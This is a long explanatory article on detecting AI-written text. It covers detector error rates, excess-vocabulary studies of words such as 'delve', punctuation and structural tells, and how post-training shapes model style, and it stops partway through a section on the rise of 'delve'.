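# Stylistic signs of AI-written text, how they are erased, and what can establish provenance instead

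## What it means to tell machine text from human text

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of human writing. AI-text detection is the attempt to establish, usually after the fact, whether such a model produced a given passage. This research predates ChatGPT. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) cites GLTR, a tool that Sebastian Gehrmann and colleagues presented in 2019, when the model to detect was GPT-2. It also cites a 2021 experiment in which untrained readers did poorly at recognising text from GPT-2's successor, GPT-3.

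Schools and publishers now check for AI-written text, usually with a detector, software that estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that editors use these imperfect tools to weed out machine-written submissions, and that writers who say they were falsely flagged cannot tell what triggered the result.

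People who try to identify machine text by reading it look for habits of vocabulary, punctuation and sentence structure. Such a habit is a "tell" if it is more frequent in model output than in comparable human writing. Tells become less reliable as developers train models to avoid them, rewriting tools known as humanizers remove them, and people pick them up from the machine prose they read. This has led to interest in other evidence of a text's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was changed afterward.

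### How a model produces text

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The process repeats until the software draws a special token that means "stop".

After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability may be on "Paris". After "On Saturday we", it may be spread over hundreds of tokens, with "went" at 20 percent, "had" at 10 percent and each of the others lower. Entropy measures this spread. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens share it. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely one. At higher values, it picks others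 more often, so the same request can produce a different text each time.

A language model assigns a passage a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. For nearly any sentence a person might write, that product is tiny but above zero, so a model could have written it. A person can also type any sentence a model has produced. Unless someone has deliberately marked the text, its wording can therefore show only that one origin is more likely than the other.

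Developers build these systems in stages. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a typical sequence, in which developers pre-train a model on a general body of data, then post-train it on various tasks, the use of software tools and demonstrations of when to refuse. Pre-training alone produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well add four more, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training, which commonly also uses ratings from people or automated judges, turns the base model into an assistant that answers. Almost all the machine text that readers see comes from assistants.

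### Four questions inside "Is this AI?"

Geng and Poibeau's main complaint is that researchers never agreed on what they were trying to detect. They compare three published definitions. Crothers and colleagues (2023) define machine-generated text as text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine". Kumarage and colleagues (2024) define it as the output of a system built on a neural language model, and Wu and colleagues (2025) as cohesive, grammatical and pertinent content from a large language model. Read literally, the Crothers definition includes a letter corrected by a spelling checker, and the Wu definition excludes a model's gibberish. None of the three specifies how much of a text must come from the machine.

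It helps to pull apart four questions that "Is this AI?" runs together:

1. Did a model produce these words?
2. Which model was it?
3. How much did a person contribute?
4. Who answers for the content?

Suppose a hydrologist drafts an article in Portuguese about her own river measurements, has a model translate it into English, then corrects the technical terms and rewrites the conclusion. The model produced most of the English wording. It is easy to identify as the source of the translated paragraphs, but no model wrote the final conclusion. The hydrologist contributed the data, the argument, the order of the paragraphs, every claim and a minority of the English wording. She alone is responsible for the article, including any figure the model got wrong in translation. This information can satisfy a journal editor who wants to know whether the research is hers, but it doesn't tell a teacher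 whether she can write English.

Geng and Poibeau use nearly the same example, a non-native speaker who translates or refines original research with a model, to argue that a detector's verdict is a poor basis for an accusation. A more practical difficulty is that Pangram, which sells a prominent detector, lists AI translations as outside the scope of its version 4.1, as Las Vergnas (2026) notes in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*. He tested it anyway on a GPT model's French translation of an abstract that *Science* published in 2015. Pangram scored the translation 50 percent "AI", and the score fell to 32 percent when he deleted four subheadings and left the body text unchanged. Las Vergnas ran only a handful of exploratory trials on one product and claims no error rate from them, but they are enough to show that the percentage is not a count of the words a model wrote.

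Whether a model produced the words is the simplest of the four questions when a text comes straight from a chatbot, but "model output" covers a wide range of prose. Geng and Poibeau had five models polish or rewrite the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, using four slightly different prompts. They ran the twenty results through Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that works from token probabilities. In one configuration, the scores ranged from 19 to 79 percent machine-generated. Turing's own paragraph scored 33 percent, and ten of the twenty machine versions scored lower. One short passage proves little about detectors in general, but it suggests that "the style of AI text" is a loose expression.

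Geng and Poibeau cite several studies in which models differ enough in style for software to sort texts by model. This matters to a company that wants to trace misuse of its own system, but a teacher or an editor rarely needs to know which model wrote a text.

How much a person contributed is much harder to determine. PAN 2025, a competition in detecting generated text, used six categories, ranging from fully human-written to "deeply-mixed" (listed in *Unibuc*, 2026, an entrant's report). The hydrologist's article counts as human-written and then machine-polished if one considers her draft, but as machine-written and then human-edited if one considers only the English. Ordinary collaboration is even harder to categorise. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues had 99 people write in an editor that logged every edit and every request to a model. The texts averaged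 459 words, and about half the tokens came from a model. Authorship switched between person and machine an average of 23 times per text. *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) objects that a verdict on the whole document cannot show where in such a text the model contributed.

Texts edited in very different ways can get the same score for AI's contribution. *MixDetect* (2026) defines the overall amount of AI editing as scope (how much of the text the model changed) multiplied by intensity (how heavily it changed that part). An essay with light changes (intensity 0.2) across 90 percent of its text scores 0.18, and so does an essay with one fifth of its text almost entirely rewritten (intensity 0.9), though most teachers would want to know which kind of editing had been done.

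Even a complete record of who typed what would cover only the wording. Las Vergnas imagines two researchers. One has a model construct an argument and accepts the result unread, while the other works out the same argument through a long critical exchange with the model. Both then ask the model to write it up, and they get identical text. No analysis of that text can tell the two researchers apart. Identical wording would be very unlikely in practice, and careful thinkers may usually leave some trace in their prose. But inferring careful thought from such traces requires an assumption about how careful thinkers write, which needs its own evidence.

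Responsibility is a separate question, settled by rules and agreements rather than by the text. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette Book Group pulled a forthcoming horror novel after people online accused its author of using generative AI to write parts of it. The author denied this and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book, according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing’s AI panic is here* (2026). If the denial is true, a model may have produced some of the words without the author choosing it, but the publisher still had to decide whether to publish them under the author's name. Las Vergnas wrote his own article in dialogue with ChatGPT and takes responsibility for all of it, whatever score a detector gives it. He reports that its Pangram score rose from 10 percent to 23 percent and then fell to 17 percent during the last revisions.

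### Three kinds of evidence

Models leave stylistic evidence in text without anyone intending it. Checking that evidence requires only the text, so most readers and all detectors rely on it. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured fourteen simple features in about 45,000 English texts, some by people and the rest by eight models. Two features were most useful for telling them apart, the variety of the vocabulary and how evenly a text spreads its use of words. Both were higher in the machine texts. A simple statistical classifier told machine from human more than 90 percent of the time for seven of the models and 79 percent of the time for the eighth, GPT-OSS 120B. The pattern did not carry over to human drafts that a model had edited. Their vocabulary became only slightly more varied, their word use became less even,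 and the fourteen features were far worse at telling edited drafts from untouched ones. But Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, report that AI-edited text is distinguishable from both human and generated text, and Shan and colleagues also found that neural detectors were much better than their own features at detecting editing. A detector's output is still only an estimate of how likely a passage is to be synthetic, as the research institute Ai2 describes it.

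A watermark is a pattern that a model's provider deliberately puts into the model's word choices. As the model writes, the provider's software uses a secret key to slightly bias the random choice of tokens. Readers see ordinary prose, but anyone with the key can test for the bias. The method needs some entropy in the choice, so a token that had to be "Paris" carries no mark. A match is evidence that a model produced the words and, because the key belongs to a particular provider, of whose model it was. Las Vergnas notes that the technique depends on the provider's cooperation, that rewriting may weaken the mark, and that the mark does not establish what the model contributed intellectually. In the hydrologist's article, a watermark from the translation could survive in the paragraphs she left unchanged. It would be correct evidence that a model chose those words, but an editor would be wrong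 to conclude from it that she did not write the paper.

Records and signatures are kept alongside the text. They include a provider's stored copies of its model's output, a document's version history, and signed metadata such as Content Credentials, an open industry standard for attaching to a file a statement of who or what made or changed it. Of these, only a record of the work can show much about a person's contribution. Las Vergnas deposited the main conversation behind his article in a public archive for that reason, but warned that such logs are partial and do not prove that the human was in control. Dycke and colleagues' logging editor could not identify the source of pasted text, so they excluded every text with a paste of more than 60 characters from outside the editor. This and their other checks reduced the collection from 452 texts to 362. Other writing records have the same limitation,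 and a patient cheat can avoid pasting by retyping the text.

### How often a test is wrong

Two numbers describe the reliability of any test that flags text as machine-written. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. If a detector flags 90 of 100 essays by a model and 2 of 100 by students, its true positive rate is 90 percent and its false positive rate is 2 percent. Making the detector stricter about what it flags usually lowers both rates. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. Geng and Poibeau point out that 85 percent accuracy means 15 percent error, which may be machine texts missed, human texts wrongly flagged, or some of each. The chance that a particular flagged essay is machine-written depends on both rates and on how common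 machine-written essays are among those tested.

To calculate either rate, someone must first sort the test texts into human and machine, and the correct sorting depends on which of the four questions is being asked. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports high false positive rates on human writing that a model had polished very lightly. Those results are errors if the question is who wrote the piece, but many are correct if the question is whether a model changed any of the wording.

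Dycke and colleagues measured how much this matters by labelling the same texts under different rules. They scored detectors with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that were correct. Pangram scored 0.93 at identifying documents that were at least half machine text. When the same rule was applied to individual sentences, it scored 0.85, with a false positive rate of 34 percent. Under a rule that a university might adopt, which lets students use a model only to polish their language, Pangram's F1 fell to 0.25 and its false positive rate rose to 60 percent. A model labelled the sentences under this rule, and its labels matched those of human annotators closely enough that mislabelling cannot explain much of the fall. The likelier cause is that the rule depends on what the student asked the model to do, while a detector's only input is the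 text.

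## Words, punctuation and sentence patterns that mark model output

How much a stylistic sign differs between model and human writing depends on which texts researchers compare. Some ask models to write on the same subjects as people. Others ask models to revise human drafts, which is closer to how many people use them. Researchers can also compare texts published before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but nobody knows which of the later texts a model wrote or edited.

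### Single words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) compares word use across years in 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024, taken from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. The paper adapts its method from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number predicted from earlier years.

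For each word and year, they computed the share of abstracts that contained the word at least once. They then predicted the 2024 share from those of 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected it. In an earlier version of the study, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), they give the formula:

expected 2024 share = 2022 share + 2 × (2022 share − 2021 share)

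If the word was declining, the bracket counts as zero. A word that rose from 10 percent of abstracts in 2021 to 11 percent in 2022 therefore has an expected share of 13 percent in 2024, while a word that fell from 11 to 10 percent has an expected share of 10 percent. Ignoring declines makes the method conservative, because a higher expected share leaves a smaller excess.

Kobak and colleagues measure the excess in two ways. The ratio is the observed share of abstracts containing a word divided by the share expected from earlier years, and the gap is the observed share minus the expected one. A word expected in 0.1 percent of abstracts but found in 2.5 percent would have a ratio of 25 and a gap of 2.4 percentage points. A word expected in 40 percent but found in 45 percent would have a ratio of only 1.125 but a gap of 5 points.

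The ratio is good for finding words that were rare until models began to use them, and such words carry some information about a single abstract. If people's own habits have not changed, people chose the rare word in at most 0.1 percent of all abstracts, so models must have been involved in at least 96 percent of the abstracts that contain it. The same calculation gives only 11 percent (5 out of 45) for the common word. But the common word is more useful for measuring how much of the literature models have affected, which depends on the gap. Its gap is 5 percent of all abstracts, compared with 2.4 percent for the rare word.

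Among the words that Kobak and colleagues single out in the PubMed data, "delves" had the highest ratio of observed to expected frequency, at 28, followed by "underscores" at 13.8 and "showcasing" at 10.7. The gap between the two frequencies was large for plainer words, at 5.2 percentage points for "potential", 4.1 for "findings" and 3.7 for "crucial".

Events can also make a word's use jump, as the Zika epidemic did for "Zika", which had a ratio of 40 in 2017. Kobak and colleagues therefore sorted 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 by hand into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate". Almost all the excess words of the pandemic years were content words. Of the 454 excess words in 2024, 379 were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. A medical event is unlikely to explain a rise in words such as "showcasing".

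The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) used a similar method on engineering abstracts and found 122 excess style words.

### From excess words to a lower bound

Each gap gives a minimum for model use. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than the trend predicts, and models are the reason, then models must have written or edited at least 5.2 percent of all abstracts. The true share is higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding "potential", and some edited abstracts would have contained the word anyway.

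Grouping words raises the lower bound on model use. Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one word from a group and compared that share with its expected value. The gap was 13.6 percentage points for a group of 291 rarer style words and 13.4 for a group of ten common ones, including "across", "additionally", "crucial" and "insights". The average, 13.5 percent, is their lower bound on the share of 2024 abstracts that models processed. By comparison, a group of four Covid words had a gap of 6.9 points in 2021, when the literature on the pandemic peaked. The two style groups share no words, so their agreement is some reassurance that the result does not depend on the choice of words. However, it does not test the assumption behind both estimates that the trend from 2021 to 2022 would have continued without models.

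A later paper from the same group shows how loose the bound is. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the fact that the observed share mixes two kinds of text. Let *h* be the share of human-only texts that contain the word, *m* the share of model-assisted texts that contain it, and *b* the share of all texts with model assistance. Then:

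observed share = (1 − *b*) × *h* + *b* × *m*

and so

*b* = (observed share − *h*) / (*m* − *h*)

The trend gives an estimate of *h*. Nobody can observe *m* directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so *b* is at least (observed share − *h*) / (1 − *h*). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 percent of the sampled abstracts, against an expected 33 percent. The plain gap is 17 points, while the new formula gives a minimum of 17/67, or about 25 percent. This minimum is close to the true *b* when nearly every model-assisted text contains at least one word from the group, because *m* is then close to 1. In simulations where *b* was known, the best group of words gave an estimate within 2 points of it.

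All of this depends on *h*, the estimate of how people would write now if they had no models. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate words that a model inserted from words that people picked up from model prose, although they expect the second effect to be much smaller and slower. That effect would raise the estimate of model use, while authors who strip out the conspicuous words lower it. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which extends the method to Korean, cites a critique that describes lexical change in its title as "not a calibrated measure" of model use. The objection is fair if someone reads the bound as a measurement. Kobak and colleagues also say that their analysis does not identify which abstracts a model processed, so the bound cannot be used against an individual.

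Having a model revise old text and checking whether the same words appear is one way to test whether models are the cause. Miletić and Falk did this for research on language technology in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026). They compared 20,259 papers from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from July 2023 to the end of 2024. They also had GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, improve a passage from each of 3,000 papers from 2022. The ten prompts they used were based on those that colleagues and students said they used.

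In the published papers, "utilize" became more common relative to "use", "comprehensive" relative to "good", and "subsequently" relative to "then". Technical vocabulary also changed, with "prompt" rising and "embedding" falling, but the words that changed in both comparisons were almost all general ones. This is what one would expect if models changed the style while the field changed its topics, and it is better evidence that models caused the change in style than the timing alone.

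Models also avoid some words and constructions, though readers are less likely to notice what is missing. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka says that ChatGPT removes "in order to" when it reviews a draft and avoids slang, the passive voice and contractions such as "gonna". She also found that in texts about diabetes, ChatGPT preferred "glucose" and Gemini "blood sugar".

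### Sentence constructions

Readers probably complain most about "it's not just X, it's Y", which linguists call negative parallelism. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tracked it and three other tells in a large sample of English-language webpages. The table gives uses per 10,000 words on pages that appeared after ChatGPT's release.

| Feature | Early 2023 | Early 2026 | Increase |
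| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative parallelism | 0.87 | 2.36 | 2.7 times |
| Typical AI vocabulary | 11.94 | 26.02 | 2.2 times |
| Em dashes | 5.79 | 11.19 | 1.9 times |
| Oxford commas | 34.04 | 55.51 | 1.6 times |

These figures compare recent web pages with earlier ones. People presumably still wrote most of the pages, so a typical model could differ from a typical person much more than the table suggests. The dating of the pages is a weak point because only about 10 to 15 percent of the pages in a given sample carry a publication date in their code, according to the methodology of the Pew Research Center, which ran the study.

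Even after nearly tripling in frequency, negative parallelism appears only about once in 4,200 words. Most short texts will contain none, whether a person or a model wrote them, and one example in a student's essay is weak evidence that a model wrote it. Several on one page would be stronger evidence. Liebergall (2026) reports in *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* that Barron's found the phrasing in 208 company documents in 2025.

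Groups of three are also considered a sign of model output, but there is less measured evidence for this. Bestvater and colleagues state that models are more likely than people to list items in threes, and Digital Watch's *Wikipedia publishes guide to spot AI-generated entries* includes the habit among the signs that Wikipedia's editors look for. Neither source gives a rate. The rise in Oxford commas is consistent with the claim, since that comma comes before the last item in a list of three or more, but their use would also rise if more people adopted the convention.

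Grammar also changes, though less conspicuously. In Miletić and Falk's data, both the later papers and the model-revised passages contained more negations and more adverbial clauses (such as "when the data are sparse"). Human writers used more compounds and joined more of their phrases with conjunctions. These differences are small in published work. A statistical model using 24 features of wording and grammar compared a paragraph from each period and identified the later one about 65 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Many of the later paragraphs may have been written without help from a language model.

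A sign of model output isn't necessarily a flaw in the writing. Miletić and Falk asked 20 specialists to compare 200 of the original passages with their revisions, without telling them which was which, and on average the specialists found the revisions clearer and more exciting.

### Document structure and Wikipedia's list

Other signs concern what a text includes and how its content is arranged. The fullest public catalogue is *Signs of AI writing*, a Wikipedia advice page by WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteer editors who collected examples from the site's articles, drafts and comments.

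Much of the catalogue covers writing that exaggerates a subject's importance. A 2024 edit to the article on the Statistical Institute of Catalonia described its founding in 1989 as "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". Another edit described the Spanish spelling of a Philippine town's name as showing an "enduring legacy" of resistance. The editors list "is a testament", "setting the stage for", "evolving landscape" and "indelible mark" among the phrases to watch. They also note that models tend to replace a specific, unusual fact with general praise, so the inventor of a train-coupling device might become a "titan of industry".

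The most common signs change over time. As of October 2026, Wikipedia's editors list Markdown, a formatting code that chatbots use and Wikipedia does not, and machine-written edit summaries. They also list disclaimers about the availability of sources, vague statements that one thing is connected with another, and stock emphasis on a subject's media coverage. Stray formatting code is stronger evidence than any adjective, because a person typing directly into Wikipedia has little reason to produce it. But it mainly shows that someone pasted text from elsewhere, and that person can remove it before posting.

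The catalogue has examples but no rates. Editors can collect only the machine text they notice, so careless pasting is probably overrepresented and well-edited output underrepresented. They present the page as advice, not as a policy or a list of banned phrases, and caution that some signs may not apply outside Wikipedia and that many also appear in human editorials, blogs and fan fiction. They also ask people not to treat the signs as the problem to fix, because removing them can hide deeper faults and make detection harder.

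Wikipedia's editors also warn readers not to rely only on detectors or their own judgment. They cite a 2025 preprint in which expert readers identified 90 percent of machine texts and wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of human ones, while people who seldom used language models did little better than chance. Their guide recommends looking for a combination of signs, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*. That helps only if the signs are somewhat independent. "Pivotal", "testament" and "enduring" in one paragraph may all come from the same taste for grand language, which some people have too.

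AI-written fiction also has structural signs. *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, a 404 Media article, describes a study of more than 50,000 machine-written short stories. These stories over-explained their themes and kept to tidy, single-thread plots, while human stories handled time in more complicated ways and left the protagonist's choices more morally ambiguous. The signs also varied by model. Events in Claude's stories escalated little, GPT overused dream sequences, and Gemini tended to describe characters from the outside. Replacing words with synonyms would not remove any of these features.

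### Repeated phrases, entropy and lexical diversity

Some signs of model output are visible only through counting. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared about eight million words of human text with the same amount from a variety of models. The human text contained 122,758 different words and the machine text 46,260. The ratio of different four-word sequences to all four-word sequences was 0.89 for the human text and 0.69 for the machine text. "One of the most" occurred 870 times in the human text and 2,787 times in the machine text, though few readers would notice that phrase as they might notice "delve". The size of these differences depends on how many different prompts produced the machine text, because similar prompts tend to get similar answers.

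The result seems to contradict Shan and colleagues, whose machine texts averaged two standard deviations above the human mean in lexical diversity and one above it in entropy. Entropy here measures how evenly a finished text spreads its use of words, not how unpredictable a model's next word is.

The two results probably differ because Shan and colleagues measured each text separately, while Massaro pooled millions of words. One person may repeat "river" thirty times in an essay about rivers, while the next writes about tax law with a different vocabulary. A model can vary its vocabulary within each essay and still draw on the same stock of words for both.

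Shan and colleagues took human texts from five domains: Wikipedia, the instruction site WikiHow, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. Entropy and lexical diversity were the most consistent signs across these domains and the eight models. Most of the other twelve features, including punctuation and sentence length, depended heavily on the domain or the model. In a smaller test of two commercial models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, lexical diversity remained informative, though it was only the fourth most useful feature for GPT-5.4-mini.

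Editing left a different trace. Shan and colleagues had three models edit 1,000 of the human texts, using 31 instructions such as to fix the grammar or make the text more concise, and analysed 273,420 results. They divided the average change in each feature by the spread of the changes. On this scale, lexical diversity rose by only 0.24 and entropy fell by 0.28. Lexical density, the proportion of content words rather than words like "the" and "of", fell by 3.10.

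That last number means that almost every edit moved the text in the same direction, but edited texts may still fall within the range of ordinary human writing. A teacher who has the student's draft could see the fall in density, but one who has only the final essay cannot tell whether editing lowered the density or the student always writes that way. This would help explain why the fourteen features together separated edited text from generated text almost perfectly, but separated it from human text much less well.

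Even the direction of a change may depend on which model edits the text. GPT-OSS 120B raised entropy, unlike the other two models. In Miletić and Falk's study, the GPT-3.5 revisions contained fewer very common function words than the originals, which suggests that lexical density rose, whereas Shan and colleagues found that it fell. The GPT-3.5 revisions also tended to have a less varied vocabulary, though not on every measure.

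### Punctuation, and why a tell needs a baseline

In 2026 *The Economist* compared the writing of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with that of its own journalists, in a study that the technology blogger Gruber (2026) quotes at length. The magazine gave the chatbots AI-generated summaries of its articles and asked them to write their own versions without consulting the web. The comparison covered 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words. To avoid mistaking its house style for human style in general, the magazine also compared the chatbots' versions with journalism from CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and with popular novels from 1950 to 2022.

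The chatbots wrote longer sentences than the human writers and used more words with Latin suffixes. The word they overused most was "and". They also used fewer commas and semicolons than the human writers, and hardly any parentheses. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer than the human writers or any other chatbot in the study.

The task probably explains part of this. *The Economist* attributes the light punctuation partly to the chatbots' failure to quote experts, but a chatbot with only a summary to work from may have nobody to quote. Miletić and Falk's revised passages also had fewer brackets than the originals, but more commas. Even the agreement about brackets may be a coincidence, because GPT-3.5 often deleted references, which academic papers commonly put in brackets.

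The finding on em dashes seems to conflict with the doubling of em dashes on the web. Older models may explain some of the difference, since pages from 2025 stay online after a chatbot's output changes. The two comparisons also probably use different kinds of human writing. Early in 2023 the average webpage in Bestvater and colleagues' sample had about six em dashes per 10,000 words, and magazine journalists may well use far more. The same chatbot prose could therefore have more em dashes than the average webpage but fewer than *The Economist*. The em dash entry in Wikipedia's list, which FlowingData quotes in *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), allows for this by comparing model output with nonprofessional human writing of the same genre.

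Nearly every sign of AI writing is easier to spot in some genres than in others, because people adapt their style to the occasion much more than models do. Alex Reinhart, a statistician who led a Carnegie Mellon study of this, says in the university's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* that models "write a certain way" and do not necessarily adapt it to the context. A formal paragraph may therefore stand out in a Reddit thread but not in a journal.

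A writer's em dashes should also be compared with those in their earlier work, as Miranda (2026) asks suspicious readers to do first in *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already Use It*. He complains that people take his dashes for a machine's, although he learned to use them from William Zinsser's writing manual years before ChatGPT. Suppose a student's 800-word essay contains four em dashes, or 50 per 10,000 words, which is more than four times the web average of early 2026. If the student's earlier essays had 45 per 10,000, the dashes are no evidence of a model, provided that the student wrote those essays without one.

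## Why models write this way and how quickly the signs fade

Language models learn to write from human text, yet their output is full of words that people seldom use. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) tried to explain this for scientific English. They collected 50 words whose use in PubMed abstracts had jumped between 2020 and 2024, excluding those with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron". They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. ChatGPT used 21 of the 50 words, including "delve", significantly more often than the original authors had.

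### The text that models learn from

Juzek and Ward checked the most obvious explanation for the 21 words, ChatGPT's training text. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what that text included, so they looked at some likely sources: scientific abstracts, Wikipedia, and a large collection of mostly news writing. The words were far rarer in all of them than in ChatGPT's abstracts.

A popular variant of this explanation is that models picked up the dialect of the people who rate their output. Technology companies often hire raters in Africa, and the journalist Alex Hern suggested in 2024 that "delve" is more common in Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in the International Corpus of English, but the test is weak because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties of English. A word that people use three times per million words would appear only about three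 times.

There are competing explanations for why models use so many em dashes. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) traces the habit to the Markdown in much technical writing online, where dashes mark list items and breaks between sections. On this account, a model learns to put dashes at boundaries, and it uses em dashes in plain prose because no other mark of this kind is correct there. Freeburg also discusses Sean Goedecke's alternative explanation, that the habit comes from digitised books from the nineteenth century, when em dashes were most popular.

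To test the Markdown theory, Freeburg had twelve models write essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to use flowing prose and no Markdown. The instruction removed nearly all headings, bullets and bold text. The theory predicts that em dashes will survive this instruction. Most did in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, where they fell only from 10.6 to 9.1 per 1,000 words. But in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 they fell from 9.1 to 0.2, and two of Meta's Llama models used none in either condition. Freeburg explains high rates as a Markdown habit that post-training amplified and low rates as one that it suppressed. This explanation fits any result, and Freeburg admits that the theory is hard to test. The results are better evidence that models that presumably learned from similar text can end up with very different punctuation, so much depends on what developers do afterwards.

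### Raters' preferences

In one common kind of post-training, raters choose the better of two answers, and developers adjust the model to produce answers like the chosen one more often. If raters slightly favour answers with certain words, the model will learn to use those words more.

Juzek and Ward tested this on 201 people in India, who compared pairs of abstracts for the same paper. ChatGPT had written both abstracts, one with at least three of the 21 words and the other with none. Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could be due to chance. In half of the pairs, one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence. In an exploratory analysis, participants preferred the other abstract in about 58 percent of those comparisons and had no clear preference in the remaining pairs.

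The experiment therefore did not show that raters like "delve", but it does not rule out that they once did. Juzek and Ward suspect that the participants already associated the word with AI, which would have given them a reason to dislike it that raters before ChatGPT's release did not have. The method also put the favoured words at a disadvantage, because telling ChatGPT to use "surpasses" in an abstract where the word doesn't fit the paper's content is likely to make the abstract worse.

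In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) let the words arise naturally. They first had a small Llama 3.2 model continue nearly 10,000 half-finished abstracts, using the versions from before and after post-training. "Underscore", for instance, rose from 4 to 125 uses per million words. They then generated hundreds of abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords and selected 30 pairs of similar length, in which one abstract had many of the words that post-training had made more common and the other had few. They excluded abstracts with "delve" and other notorious words, so this experiment doesn't measure how raters feel about "delve" either.

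The participants came from countries, mostly African, like those where companies recruit raters. In 4,039 ratings, they chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4 percent of the time. A simple test puts the probability of such a result by chance below one in a hundred, but it treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. They report a highly significant result, but it compares the 52.4 percent with zero. The relevant comparison is with 50 percent, and the preference is only about 1.5 of the model's standard errors away from that. The experiment is encouraging for the theory but doesn't settle whether it is correct.

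Even a real preference of this size may seem too small to matter, but training can amplify it. Meta trained Llama 3 with direct preference optimisation, which makes answers that raters chose more likely and answers that they rejected less likely. In the idealised mathematics of this method, if raters choose version A over version B with odds *r*, then:

new odds of writing A rather than B = old odds × *r*^(1/β)

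The setting β limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. A preference of 52.4 percent means that *r* is 52.4/47.6, or 1.10. If β is 0.1, a common value, the formula raises 1.10 to the tenth power, so A becomes about 2.6 times as likely relative to B as it was before training. A preference that no rater would notice could therefore change a model's style, though this effect alone would not explain an increase from 4 uses of "underscore" to 125.

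Post-training also includes training on example answers, which could favour certain words too, though Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that it does. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that commercial detectors tend to judge text from base models to be human. This is further evidence that the habits come from post-training, whichever part of it is responsible, because base models should show them as well if they came mainly from the pretraining text.

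### The narrowing of output

Post-training also makes a model's choices less varied. Juzek and Ward found evidence of this while studying "delve". They ran two versions of Llama 2, from before and after post-training, on the 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions of them, and computed the average entropy per word.

| Text | Before post-training | After post-training | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
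| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 | 35% |
| ChatGPT's abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 | 46% |

Before post-training, Llama's predictions were about equally open on the two kinds of text. Afterwards, they were narrower on both, and more so on ChatGPT's. Since ChatGPT is another company's model, this suggests that the two companies' post-training pushed their models in a similar direction. Juzek and Ward caution that the difference may come from features of ChatGPT's text other than the 21 words.

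When post-training narrows a model's word choices, a mild habit can become a recognizable sign of AI text. Suppose that human authors begin a summary with "explores" 20 percent of the time and use a dozen other verbs the rest of the time. A model with the same habits would be hard to spot by its verbs. If post-training raises "explores" to 60 percent, no single summary looks strange, but thousands of unrelated people who use the model submit summaries that begin with the same verb. This fits Massaro's finding that machine text repeats more of its four-word phrases than human text does.

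### The rise and fall of "delve"

Almost all of the 21 words were already slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT. The public noticed "delve" in the spring of 2024, and it soon became a standard joke about AI writing. Juzek and Ward cite social media posts about such words from 30 March and 1 April, and one from 8 April in which OpenAI acknowledged the overuse.

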